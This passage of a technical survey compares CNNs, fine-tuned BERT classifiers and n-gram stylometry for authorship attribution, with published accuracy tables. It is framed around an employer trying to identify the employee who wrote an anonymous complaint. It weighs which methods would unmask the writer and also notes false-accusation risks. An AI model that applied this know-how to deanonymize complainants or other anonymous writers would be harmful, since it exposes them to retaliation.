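| Blogs | 10 | 52.5 (topics) | 59.0 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| Blogs | 50 | 41.6 (SCAP) | 43.0 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Twitter | 10 | 91.7 (word stems) | 96.2 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Twitter | 50 | 82.5 (SCAP) | 80.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Reddit | 10 | 46.5 (SCAP) | 36.2 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
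| Reddit | 50 | 30.3 (SCAP) | 20.1 | 37.2 | 27.7 |

The character CNN beat every older method except on film reviews. Among ten Enron employees it made about 7 errors per 100 emails, compared with 17 for SCAP. The word CNN was much less reliable, scoring more than ten points below SCAP on film reviews and about ten below on Reddit. This suggests that spelling, punctuation and emoticons do much to identify these writers. Adding words to characters helped only on the blogs, where subject matter separates the authors well.

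### Greetings, signatures and hashtags

Some of these scores probably reflect shortcuts as much as style. Ruder and colleagues suspect that their networks did so well on the Enron emails because they picked up greetings, farewells and signatures. The researchers had deleted everything outside the body of each message, but signatures are part of the body. An anonymous complaint has no signature, so the gap between 93.1 and 83.1 is weaker evidence about anonymous writing than it seems.

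The Twitter scores have a similar problem, because the researchers only converted the tweets to lower case, so the network could use hashtags and the names of accounts that a person often mentions. Removing those clues lowers the scores of all the methods, as Layton had found in 2010. The users were also unusual because they were celebrities, who promote themselves by repeating similar messages.

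The Reddit data come closest to the situation of a pseudonymous writer. All the comments came from one forum, so topic gives less help in identifying the writer, and Ruder and colleagues think that people there adapt to the thread they are replying to. The 37.2% score among 50 users is still over 18 times better than guessing, and each attribution is based on a single, usually very short, comment.

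### From ten authors to a thousand

Ruder and colleagues then compared their best networks with SCAP on larger groups, up to all 144 Enron authors and 1,000 authors each for blogs, Twitter and Reddit. The character CNN kept its lead on every dataset except Twitter, and was more than 16 points ahead of SCAP with all 144 Enron authors. On Twitter, SCAP did better as the number of authors grew. Ruder and colleagues attribute this to SCAP keeping an exact list of each person's n-grams, so that a hashtag only one user writes stays tied to that user. A network's smoother function may blur the boundaries between hundreds of people.

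These larger tests had more authors to tell apart and fewer texts to learn from for each added author, because the researchers picked the most prolific authors first. Shrestha, Sierra and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Authorship Attribution of Short Texts*, separated these two difficulties by using 200 tweets from every author. They also replaced web addresses, usernames and numbers with placeholders, which removed some of the shortcuts. Their network takes overlapping pairs of characters as input, so "uhm" becomes "uh" and "hm", and learns a 300-number embedding for each pair. The older method in the table is the program mentioned earlier that combines n-grams with recurring phrase patterns.

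| Authors | CNN on character pairs | Best older method | CNN on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.6% | 42.5% | 24.1% |
| 200 | 48.1% | 41.1% | 20.8% |
| 500 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.5% | 30.3% | 12.7% |

Increasing the number of candidate authors from 100 to 1,000 lowered the best network's accuracy by only 14 percentage points. With 1,000 candidates, it identified the author of a single tweet more than a third of the time, compared with one time in a thousand by guessing. The number of known tweets per author mattered just as much. Among 50 authors, accuracy was 76.1% with 1,000 tweets each and 54.2% with 50 tweets each.

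Bots account for part of this success. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that 15 of their 50 authors behaved like automated accounts, for example by always posting a headline followed by a link. When they removed these accounts, the CNN's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.3%. A simpler classifier using character n-grams fell further, from 70.3% to 60.9%, so the CNN's lead grew.

They also checked which parts of a tweet the network relied on by calculating how much a small change in each part's embedding would change the chosen author's score. In the tweets of one human user, the interjection "uhm" and runs of dots stood out. Across all the authors, unusual emoticons such as "(:" and ";D" produced some of the strongest filter responses. A careful writer could notice and drop these habits, unlike the rate at which they use "of".

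### Longer texts and votes

Most CNNs read a limited amount of text. The networks of Ruder and colleagues accept up to 3,000 characters or 500 words, about the length of the complaint. A program can attribute a longer text by classifying it in pieces and combining the predictions.

Rhodes trained a convolutional network on novels from a 2012 competition, with one book for training and one for testing from each of 14 science fiction authors. The network used word embeddings and filters covering three, four and five words. It identified the author of only 20.52% of the sentence fragments, about three times the rate expected from guessing. When Rhodes combined the predictions for each book's fragments by voting, the network identified the author of nine of the 14 books.

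The network's votes were biased toward the authors with the most training text. Rhodes corrected for this by dividing each author's votes by that author's share of all predictions, which raised the result to 12 of 14. The best competitor had 13, and the average was 7.35. An attacker with one anonymous text has no such batch of predictions and would have to estimate the bias from held-back samples.

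Voting works for novels because they have thousands of sentences. Suppose a network is right about 20% of sentences and spreads its errors evenly over the 13 other authors. In 1,000 sentences, the true author gets about 200 votes and each rival about 60. In a 25-sentence complaint, the true author gets about five and each rival one or two, so one of the 13 will sometimes come first by chance.

Results on so few books are also unstable. In *Experiments with Convolutional Neural Networks for Multi-Label Authorship Attribution*, Boumber, Zhang and Mukherjee (2018) ran a standard word-based CNN on two tasks from the competition. It correctly attributed 13 of the 14 novels in one task, but only three texts in a smaller task with eight authors, where a support vector machine reached 87.5% accuracy.

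### Anonymous conference papers

In double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. In *The Myth of Double-Blind Review Revisited*, Caragea, Uban and Dinu (2019) tested whether a neural network could identify who wrote papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in computational linguistics. They collected 4,412 ACL papers and 1,027 EMNLP papers published by 2014, and kept authors with at least three papers.

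Their network runs one set of filters over a paper's words in segments of 100, and another over sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective followed by noun. It also uses the counts of common function words and the number of times the paper cites each researcher. It combines its predictions for all the segments into one ranking of authors.

Their accuracy measure is more lenient than those above. Most papers have several authors, and a prediction counts as right if at least one of them is among the network's ten best guesses. With 100 candidates, random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The table gives results for the 100 most prolific authors of each conference.

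| What the program used | ACL | EMNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.88% | 78.49% |
| Cited authors only | 86.67% | 78.49% |
| Words of the paper only | 48.29% | 56.98% |
| Parts of speech and function words only | 26.70% | 31.82% |
| No network, just the ten most cited names | 54.86% | 57.80% |

Nearly all the evidence of authorship that the network found came from the reference list. Researchers cite themselves and their collaborators, so guessing the ten people a paper cites most is right more than half the time. Writing style added little, but Caragea and colleagues had converted the text to lower case and deleted the punctuation, which removed many of the clues that character CNNs use.

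Well-known authors were also in much greater danger of being identified. With all 922 ACL authors as candidates, the network's accuracy fell to 47.59%, below the 57.25% achieved with the simple list of cited names. Caragea and colleagues conclude that double-blind review still protects people who have published little. A real attacker would face a harder task, because the study used published papers instead of anonymous submissions and every test paper had an author among the candidates.

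Removing the references from a paper does not make it anonymous. Boumber and colleagues took 400 papers by 20 highly cited machine learning researchers and deleted the titles, names and bibliographies. Their CNN, which averages its predictions over all the sentences of a paper, identified the exact set of authors for 65.3% of the papers. The text still contained formulas, captions and each researcher's subject matter, so this result also reflects more than style.

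Reviewers can now find out more easily who wrote a paper. In February 2024, ACL ended its anonymity period, which had restricted the posting of papers online around the time of review, according to Pranav, Storks and Lauscher in *The Double Bind*. By 2025, elite institutions posted 52% of their papers as preprints, compared with 36% for other institutions. Pranav and colleagues also found that papers from elite institutions received higher scores when reviewers knew who had written them.

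### What replaced convolutional networks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Syntax Encoding with Application in Authorship Attribution*, added a second set of filters to a CNN to capture sentence structure. A parser draws a grammatical tree for each sentence, and the network receives the path from the top of the tree to each word. Using structure alone, the network correctly attributed only 10.08% of the CCAT50 news stories, which were written by 50 journalists. Combining structure with character trigrams raised accuracy to 81.0%, from a previous best of 76.5%. On film reviews, the combined network reached 96.16%, compared with 95.21% for a 2017 CNN on character n-grams that had already outperformed SCAP. On blogs by 50 authors it scored 56.73%, which BERT classifiers have since exceeded.

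Pretrained transformers such as BERT then overtook CNNs, and *Layered Insights* (2025) describes them as the state of the art. A CNN like that of Ruder and colleagues learns its filters only from the candidates' texts, and each filter covers only a few characters or words at a time. A pretrained transformer has already learned patterns of language from a huge body of general text, and it can relate words that are far apart.

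Researchers still use CNNs for authorship attribution. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis*, reviewed 93 studies from 2015 to 2024 and found that CNNs and BERT were the most common deep learning models for attribution, with ten articles each. They also describe a 2021 study in which Suman and colleagues got better results on tweets when a CNN took single characters and character pairs as input than when it took BERT's embeddings. This result compares two inputs to a CNN, so it doesn't show that a CNN outperforms a fine-tuned BERT.

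Two studies from 2025 still report good results. In one, *An ensemble deep learning model for author identification through multiple features*, Yuan Zhang feeds word statistics and word embeddings into separate CNNs and combines their predictions. The system identified the correct author 80.29% of the time among four authors and 78.44% among thirty, beating the rival methods by at least three and four percentage points, respectively. The result for thirty authors is more impressive because random guessing would be right only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for four.

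Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, addresses the narrower problem of checking whether the owner of an email account wrote a message sent from it. The method trains one small character CNN per employee to verify authorship. In a test on one Enron employee, the network accepted 60 of his 62 emails and rejected all 86 written by colleagues. A Naive Bayes classifier on word counts wrongly accepted 12 of the 86. Dube did not compare the network with BERT, so the study does not show whether CNNs are still competitive, but they need little computing power. Training one took under 11 minutes on a laptop-class processor, so the company could train one for each of its 40 employees in about seven hours.

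It could then run the complaint through all 40 networks, but 86 emails classified without a mistake are too few to rely on. A network that wrongly accepts 3% of other people's messages would still make no mistakes on 86 of them about 7% of the time. Across 39 innocent employees, that error rate would produce one false accusation on average. Dube also tested on emails from colleagues who had supplied training examples, and all the texts were emails, not web reviews.

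## Fine-tuned BERT classifiers

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT at Google on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, then released it for others to use. Because BERT is already trained on general English, the company's consultant only has to adapt it to the 40 employees, using the 160 training emails from each.

### Pretraining on hidden words

BERT processes text as tokens from a fixed list of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and BERT splits rare words into pieces, so "whistleblowing" might become "whistle" and "blowing". It ignores extra spaces and line breaks, so it can't learn a writer's habit of typing two spaces after a period, although a character CNN could.

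During pretraining, BERT has to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens. A blank replaces 80% of these, as in "I am ___ forward to your reply", a random token replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. The random and unchanged tokens are meant to keep the network from depending on blanks, which real texts don't contain. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with the 30,000 tokens as labels. Nobody has to label anything by hand, since the original text supplies the answers. BERT also practices judging whether one passage follows another.

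To make these predictions, BERT represents each token by 768 numbers and passes them through 12 layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention updates every token using all the others:

$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here *v*ⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token *j*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is a learned score for how much token *j* matters to token *i*. The second formula is softmax again, so the weights *a* add up to 1. In "charge the card", if the scores for updating "charge" are 1 for itself, 0 for "the" and 2 for "card", the weights are 24%, 9% and 67%, and the new numbers for "charge" come mostly from "card". In the phrase "in charge of payroll", they would come from other words. The GloVe embedding of "charge" is the same in both phrases.

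Each BERT layer does 12 attention calculations in parallel, each with different learned weights. Attention can connect any two tokens in the text, so BERT can represent a habit such as beginning with "While" and putting the main point three lines later. The standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters, about 500 times as many as Ruder and colleagues' character CNN would need to distinguish among the company's 40 employees.

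### BertAA step by step

In December 2020 Fabien and colleagues published BertAA, one of the first thorough tests of a fine-tuned language model for authorship attribution. They added a single layer to BERT.

The program first puts a special marker in front of the email and another at the end. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including the two markers. The opening marker has no meaning of its own, but attention fills its 768 numbers with information from the rest of the email. After the last layer, the program keeps only this list of numbers, *h*, and computes the probability of each author *c*:

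$$p(c \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh)$$

*W* is a table with one row of 768 weights per author. For 40 employees that makes 30,720 new weights, which start out random.

Suppose there are three candidates and *h* has only three numbers, (1, −0.5, 2). To score a candidate, the classifier multiplies each number in *h* by that candidate's corresponding weight and adds the products.

| Candidate | Weights in *W* | Score | Probability |
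|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 17 | 0.8, −0.4, 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.8 | 78% |
| Employee 23 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 9% |
| Employee 31 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 | −0.3 − 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.0 | 13% |

If Employee 17 wrote the email, the loss is −ln 0.78, or about 0.24. If Employee 31 wrote it, the loss is 2.04, and training makes a larger correction. It adds a small multiple of *h* to Employee 31's row of *W*, in proportion to the 87% probability the classifier gave to other employees. It subtracts a small multiple of *h* from each of the other rows, in proportion to the probability that employee wrongly received. With a step size of 0.1, the three scores become 2.39, 0.55 and 1.46, and Employee 31's probability rises from 13% to 25%.

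Real steps are thousands of times smaller, and they also change BERT itself. Fabien and colleagues adjusted all 110 million parameters along with *W*, so that *h* came to contain whatever separated the candidates. In *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis*, Matsubara, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned BERT with one whose parameters they left unchanged, training only a final classifier. On Japanese shop reviews, with 100 reviewers and 400 reviews from each, the fine-tuned version was right 86% of the time and the unchanged version 78%.

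Fabien and colleagues trained for five epochs, or passes through all the training texts, in most tests. Practitioners usually recommend two to four, but on the IMDb62 film reviews accuracy was still rising slowly after ten. Fine-tuning for tasks of ordinary size takes a few hours at most on a graphics processor, according to Devlin and colleagues, so an employer could easily afford it.

### Texts longer than 512 tokens

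The 500-word complaint is probably about 650 tokens, which is too long for BERT. The simplest solution is to drop the end of the text. Tyo and colleagues instead split each text into pieces of 512 tokens, classified each piece separately and took the majority vote.

Voting works poorly with so few pieces. The complaint would yield one full piece and a remainder of about 140 tokens. Suppose the classifier gives Employee 17 a probability of 40% and Employee 23 a probability of 35% on the first piece, then 15% and 50% on the second. Each employee has one vote. Averaging the probabilities (soft voting) favors Employee 23, with 42.5% to 27.5%. But it also gives the short remainder as much influence as the long piece, so the consultant might weight the pieces by length.

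The pieces can also overlap. In a 2019 Japanese study, Tanaka and colleagues moved a 510-token window along each text in regular steps and combined the results, which worked better than using only the first 510 tokens.

### Emails, film reviews and blogs

Fabien and colleagues tested BertAA on the 5 to 100 most prolific authors in each of three collections of Enron emails, film reviews and blogs. They took the emails from each employee's "Sent" folder and discarded those with fewer than ten tokens and the 13% that contained the sender's name. They did not filter the reviews or blogs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

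| Authors | Enron emails | Film reviews | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.95 | 99.6 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 65.4 |
| 25 | 98.7 | 93.2 | 65.3 |
| 50 | 98.1 | 90.7 | 59.7 |
| 75 | 97.6 | 88.3 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 58.8 |

BertAA misclassified only two of 4,104 test emails from five Enron employees. The test emails were a fifth of the total, so it had about 3,300 training emails per person, roughly 20 times as many as in the company's case.

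The subject matter of the emails probably explains much of this success. Fabien and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies after deleting function words and stripping word endings, which removes most of what stylometry measures. It still identified the sender 88.3% of the time among 100 employees, while a classifier that used only style measurements, such as word length, capital letters and punctuation, reached 15.8%. The dataset excluded emails that contained the sender's name, but the remaining emails still included the names of clients, colleagues and projects, few of which would appear in an anonymous complaint about managers.

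Accuracy is lower on the blog posts, but it hardly depends on the number of candidates: 61.3% among five bloggers and 58.8% among 100. The result for 100 is far more impressive, and the five most prolific bloggers must be unusually hard to tell apart. One reason may be the exact duplicates that Tyo and colleagues later found in the collection, because a program can only guess when the same post appears under two usernames.

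In 2020, BertAA, by Fabien and colleagues, set a record of 65.4% accuracy in attributing texts to ten bloggers, compared with 61.2% for the CNN of Ruder and colleagues. With fifty bloggers, the gap was wider, 59.7% to 49.4%. But a CNN that used sentence structure had already reached 64.1% and 56.7% in 2018. BertAA's lead of one to three points over that CNN is weak evidence that it is better, because Fabien and colleagues copied the rival scores from the original papers, whose teams had selected bloggers and prepared their texts differently.

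On IMDb62, which has 1,000 reviews from each of 62 reviewers, BertAA reached 93.0% accuracy after ten epochs, even with added style features, while the best CNN, which used sentence structure, reached 96.2%. Fabien and colleagues concluded that their method struggles with more authors and less text, and that police investigations may not supply enough text. That conclusion is now out of date, at least for film reviews. In 2022 Tyo and colleagues got 98.8% from a similar BERT classifier on the same collection, so BertAA's lower score probably had more to do with how it was trained than with any limit of BERT. The BertAA study doesn't show whether BERT also beats well-built n-gram systems, because the word-frequency classifier it used for comparison was not a strong baseline.

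### Bloggers whom the classifier never named

BertAA failed to recognize some of the ten bloggers, so its macro-F1, the average of each author's F1 score, was only 56.7%.

Training with cross-entropy can produce a classifier that never names some authors, even if the program has no bugs. Suppose BERT cannot tell bloggers A and B apart, and A wrote 60% of their posts. BERT minimizes the loss by giving A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40% for every post. The program picks the more probable author, so it attributes all of their posts to A.

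To correct this, Fabien and colleagues trained two more classifiers. One used style measurements, including the frequency of 12 punctuation marks, and the other used the 100 most frequent two- and three-character sequences. A final classifier combined their probabilities with BERT's. Macro-F1 rose from 56.7% to 61.4%, but accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.4%.

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, 60 by A and 40 by B. Adding style features lets the program recognize some of B's posts, but it also starts to mistake some of A's posts for B's.

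| | BERT alone | With style features |
|---|---|---|
| A's posts identified | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| B's posts identified | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 57% |
| F1 for A | 75.0% | 60.6% |
| F1 for B | 0% | 52.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 37.5% | 56.6% |

Macro-F1, like macro-accuracy, gives every author equal weight, so ignoring B lowers it sharply. In the real blog tests, adding style features lowered accuracy for every number of authors from 5 to 100, but raised macro-F1 by an average of 2.7% (relative). The features had almost no effect on the Enron results.

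This failure is worse for the company than the overall accuracy suggests, because if the classifier never predicts Employee 23, it will attribute anything Employee 23 wrote to a colleague.

### One output head per author

BertAA has one output layer that divides probability among the candidate authors. Barlas and Stamatatos (2020) instead gave each author a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared language model. Each head learns to predict the tokens in one author's texts. The program attributes an unsigned text to the author whose head predicts it best. Fabien et al. and Tyo et al. both describe this method.

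The measure is perplexity, which is low when the text is easy to predict. For a text of *n* tokens to which a head gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose the text has four tokens. Employee 17's head gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.0025, so the perplexity is 4.5. Employee 23's head gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a perplexity of 7.1. The program picks Employee 17 because the perplexity is lower. In practice it first has to normalize the scores, because a head trained on a writer with a narrow range of subjects may give a high perplexity to every other text, whoever wrote it.

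The idea comes from a 2015 system by Bagnall, which used an older kind of network that processes text one character at a time. According to Tyo and colleagues, Bagnall once accidentally ran the system without the shared network, and the heads alone were still competitive. Barlas and Stamatatos compared several shared models, including BERT, on texts by the 21 students in the CMCC collection and found that pretrained models improved on Bagnall's network.

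The method did badly when Tyo and colleagues tested it more widely. The table shows macro-accuracy in percent.

| Test | BERT with one shared output layer | BERT with one head per author |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT50 news | 65.7 | 63.4 |
| CMCC, random split | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| CMCC, new topic | 49.2 | 57.1 |
| Guardian, random split | 84.2 | 66.7 |
| Guardian, new topic | 75.6 | 61.8 |

Giving each author a separate head produced a clear lead only on CMCC texts about a new topic. That result is doubtful, because the method scored higher on new topics than on familiar ones, which suggests chance variation in a collection of 756 texts. The method was also too slow to train on the larger collections. A head that covers BERT's whole vocabulary needs about 23 million weights per author, compared with 768 in BertAA.

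Greater computing power has made a more demanding version practical. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) further pretrained an entire language model on each candidate's writings and then compared perplexities. They matched or exceeded the best published results on several standard collections. Because the method gives a probability for every word, an analyst can see which words made the text look like one candidate's work, which BertAA does not show.

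### Romanian stories

The original BERT was pretrained only on English, but researchers have since pretrained versions for many other languages. In *BERT-Based Authorship Attribution on the Romanian Dataset Called ROST*, Avram (2025) fine-tuned a Romanian version on 400 stories, articles and other texts by ten authors. Avram (2023) is an earlier preprint of the same experiment.

The texts run from 91 to 39,195 words, so Avram cut them into pieces of at most 200 words, a length that worked better than 91 or 400 in preliminary tests. This gave 6,832 pieces, between 106 and 1,966 per author. She split the whole texts into training and test sets before cutting them, so that no story had pieces in both. Training took three epochs and about four minutes.

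She repeated this with three random divisions. Macro-accuracy was 87.4%, 82.0% and 83.3%, where guessing would give 10%. Results for individual authors varied far more. BERT recognized 97% of Emil Gârleanu's pieces in the first division and 60% in the second. In the first, nearly half of the pieces it attributed to him were by someone else. It also repeatedly confused Barbu Delavrancea with Liviu Rebreanu, whose texts come from adjoining periods (1884 to 1909 and 1908 to 1935). Some of the other authors wrote in different centuries, which probably made them easier to separate than 40 colleagues of the same generation.

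In an earlier study of the same collection, the best of five methods that counted only prepositions, adverbs and conjunctions reached 80.9%. Avram warns that this figure is not directly comparable with BERT's. The older methods learned from a few hundred whole texts and classified 98, while BERT learned from about 5,000 short pieces and classified up to 2,037.

### Japanese novels

Kanda, Jin and Zaitsu (2025), in *Integrated ensemble of BERT- and features-based models for authorship attribution*, tested BERT on much less text. They used only the first 510 tokens of each work, with 20 works from each of ten Japanese authors. BERT trained on 16 works per author, or about 8,000 tokens, which is much closer to what an attacker might collect about an ordinary person than the thousands of emails in the Enron test.

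One team fine-tuned five BERT-family models that other teams had pretrained on Wikipedia, out-of-copyright literature, both together, general web text, and business news. They also trained six classifiers on counts of character pairs, words, and grammatical phrase patterns, and combined models by soft voting. The table gives the best macro-F1 in each group for works by ten living novelists, including Haruki Murakami.

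| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier on counted features | 0.800 |
| Best single BERT | 0.823 |
| Best combination of counted-feature classifiers | 0.889 |
| Best combination of BERTs | 0.902 |
| Best combination of both kinds | 0.960 |

The two kinds of model evidently make different mistakes, so combining them can correct some errors. Even the weakest models helped in some combinations. The top score is somewhat inflated, because Kanda and colleagues tried 1,482 combinations and reported the ones that did best on the test. Averaging all eleven models, which involves no such choice, gave 0.950, much better than any single model. An attacker who has fine-tuned one BERT could therefore improve the result with little extra effort by adding a few classifiers that count features.

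They ran the same experiment on ten older authors, such as Natsume Soseki, whose works are in the public domain. The BERT pretrained only on Wikipedia scored 0.642, and the one pretrained only on literature scored 0.969. The literary model had an unfair advantage because its pretraining material contained the works used in the test. Without the two models that had processed these works, the best combination reached 0.92. This suggests that published writers may be easier to identify with a model pretrained on their books, even without author labels. Few of the company's employees would have published work in a model's pretraining material.

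### Short reviews and a thousand writers

Matsubara and colleagues, who include researchers at a security company and a Japanese center against cybercrime, want to trace criminals on hidden forums. They first tested their methods on public reviews from the Japanese shopping site Rakuten Ichiba, which are closer to what an ordinary person writes online. The median review by the 100 most prolific customers has 60 characters.

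Fine-tuned BERT correctly identified which of these 100 customers wrote a review 77% of the time when it had 100 reviews from each customer, and 86% of the time when it had 400. The true author was among its top five guesses 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. An investigator could use such a shortlist without trusting the top guess.

BERT became unreliable with more customers. The next table shows its accuracy with 186 reviews per person, averaged over five runs that each held back a different fifth of the reviews. The last column is the standard deviation between runs.

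| Customers | Accuracy | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.6% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 79.2% | 0.5 |
| 400 | 64.2% | 0.5 |
| 600 | 47.2% | 17.3 |
| 800 | 44.4% | 22.1 |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 2.5 |

The jump in variation at 600 and 800 customers means that training failed badly in some runs, while others probably continued the earlier trend. Matsubara and colleagues attribute this to the large number of classes, which made training sensitive to rounded arithmetic and the learning-rate schedule. The performance of a simple classifier on character sequences declined smoothly and was better than BERT's from 600 customers on. For large groups, researchers now more often train BERT on pairs of texts, which also avoids retraining it whenever a candidate is added.

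Matsubara and colleagues also looked at the mistakes. Some reviews were too short to reveal anything, such as "It was good", and others consisted of stock phrases that many customers use, such as thanks for a prompt delivery. Product words such as "smartphone case" misled the program by tying a customer to a purchase. The 500-word complaint is far longer than these reviews, but stock phrases and workplace vocabulary could cause the same problems.

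In these tests, the classifier always learned from the same kind of text that it later had to identify, and the true author was always a candidate. *IDIOLEX* (2026) removes both advantages by using a Spanish collection in which the test texts come from a domain absent from the training data and the true author may not be among the candidates. The researchers classified single sentences, and their program answered "unknown" when the two highest probabilities were too close together. Fine-tuned BERT was right 28% of the time. The researchers' own model, trained specifically to represent personal and regional style, reached 38% with added word features.

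## Neural classifiers and counted features on the same tests

According to Tyo and colleagues, four publications between 2017 and 2021 each reported a different best method for identifying writers: a text compression program, a recurrent neural network, BERT, and character n-grams. Each team chose its own texts, comparison methods and measure of success. Whether a neural classifier beats stylometry depends heavily on those choices and on how much each candidate author has written.

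### Three kinds of stylometry

Papers use "stylometry" for three kinds of program that differ greatly in strength. Some count only function words. Others compute hand-designed style statistics, such as average word length or the share of capital letters. The most powerful count thousands of character sequences, often together with words and grammatical patterns.

Fabien and colleagues compared BertAA with hand-designed statistics that left out function words. On texts by 100 Enron employees, BertAA scored 97.0% and the statistics scored 15.8%. This gap is therefore no evidence that BERT beats function words, let alone a good n-gram system.

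Altakrori and colleagues built a better set of 371 style statistics, including the frequencies of 277 function words. They trained a linear classifier on Guardian articles about one topic and tested it on other topics, with 13 columnists as candidates. It was right 61.2% of the time with the style statistics and 77.3% with character n-grams. They also counted part-of-speech n-grams, which are runs of grammatical categories, such as article, adverb, adjective, noun for "a very late reply". Adding word n-grams and part-of-speech n-grams to the style statistics raised accuracy to 83.3%. Whether a neural network that scored 70% beat stylometry would therefore depend on which of these feature sets a researcher compared it with.

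Two n-gram systems may score very differently on the same collection. Wang describes a 2020 experiment in which Barlas and Stamatatos tested language models on the CMCC student texts, in genres absent from the training data. The best versions of their four models averaged 77%, and a support vector machine on character trigrams got 45%. Tyo and colleagues' n-gram system reached 84.1% on new genres in the same collection. The two teams may have divided the texts differently, but the 39-point gap between the n-gram systems suggests that character trigrams alone understate what the best counting methods can do.

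### The VALLA benchmark

Tyo and colleagues built VALLA so that every method would be trained on the same texts and evaluated on the same test. Their n-gram system combines several linear classifiers that use character n-grams, part-of-speech n-grams and summary statistics. Their BERT classifier is similar to BertAA.

They also tested a compression method. A compression program saves space by predicting the next character, and the better it predicts, the smaller the file. The method builds one predictor from each candidate's known writing and attributes the unsigned text to the candidate whose predictor would compress it most.

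The table gives macro-accuracy in percent and orders the collections by average amount of text per author. The compression method was too slow to run on two of the collections.

| Collection | Words per author | N-grams | Compression | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN20 fan fiction | 6,000 | 43.52 | – | 23.83 |
| CMCC student texts | 22,000 | 86.51 | 62.30 | 60.32 |
| Guardian opinion | 36,000 | 100 | 86.28 | 84.23 |
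| CCAT50 news | 50,000 | 76.68 | 69.36 | 65.72 |
| Blogs, 50 authors | 162,000 | 72.28 | 72.16 | 74.95 |
| IMDb62 film reviews | 348,000 | 98.81 | 95.90 | 98.80 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 420,000 | 57.69 | – | 59.11 |
| Average of all seven | | 76.50 | | 66.71 |

The n-gram system scored highest on five of the seven collections, although its 0.01-point lead on IMDb62 is effectively a tie. Its other four leads were between 11 and 26 points, while BERT's two were under three points. The compression method also did better than BERT on three of the five collections where both ran.

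Tyo and colleagues concluded that the n-gram system is the better choice when there are fewer than about 50,000 words per author, and BERT when there are more than about 100,000. This fits the table only roughly. No collection has between 50,000 and 162,000 words per author, so the point where BERT overtakes the n-gram system is a guess. BERT also had no lead on IMDb62, which has twice as much text per author as the blogs.

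Wang reports that Huang and colleagues' method, which adapts a whole language model to each candidate, did better than n-grams on the 50 bloggers but worse on the CCAT50 news stories. The best CCAT50 result in VALLA, 83.2%, came not from n-grams but from a neural network that takes the grammatical structure of each sentence as input.

By this rule of thumb, the company should use n-grams, because it has about 30,000 tokens per employee, well below 50,000 words. BertAA's best result on the Enron collection used about 20 times as many emails per person.

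### Short Japanese reviews

In April 2026, Matsubara and colleagues compared counted features with BERT on much shorter texts, the Japanese shop reviews they had used to measure the effect of fine-tuning. They tested four methods under identical conditions. The first was a linear classifier on the frequencies of two- and three-character sequences. The second was a fine-tuned BERT, and the third was a BERT with fixed parameters and a trained final classifier. The fourth was a network that learns to place reviews by the same customer close together and attributes a new review to the customer whose known reviews are nearest.

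The table gives accuracy among 100 customers.

| Method | 100 reviews each | 400 reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 73.7% | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| BERT with fixed parameters | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Nearest known reviews | 69.0% | 77.9% |

Fine-tuned BERT won by about three points, and the two other neural methods lost to the character counts. The reviews averaged 118 characters, so even with 400 reviews per customer, each customer's training text came to only about 38,000 characters, or perhaps 20,000 words. VALLA's rule favors n-grams at that size. BERT may have won anyway because it learned from 320 labeled reviews per customer, while VALLA's small collections have only 34 to 100 texts per author.

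BERT's lead was fragile, though. It led by 81.4% to 79.0% with 200 reviews from each of 100 customers, but by only 79.2% to 78.8% in a separate experiment with 186 reviews from each customer. In that second experiment, Matsubara and colleagues also varied the number of customers and recorded the training time.

| Customers | Character sequences | Training time | Fine-tuned BERT | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
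| 10 | 90.1% | 3 seconds | 93.6% | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 78.8% | 39 seconds | 79.2% | 21 minutes |
| 400 | 63.1% | 7 minutes | 64.2% | 96 minutes |
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 51 minutes | 50.1% | 4.9 hours |

Among 1,000 customers, the true author was in the top ten guesses 74.5% of the time with character counts and 72.2% with BERT. Matsubara and colleagues suggest using character counts, which need less computation, to reduce a long list to a few names, and then BERT to choose among them. An investigator with a long list of suspects could do this on one ordinary graphics card. The method fails if the first step drops the true author, which happened about a quarter of the time in this test when the list was cut to ten.

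### New topics and new genres

In the tests so far, the candidates' known writing resembled the text to be identified. Tyo and colleagues also tested the methods on topics and genres that the training texts did not cover. The table gives macro-accuracy in percent.

| Test | N-grams | Compression | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMCC, random split | 86.51 | 62.30 | 60.32 |
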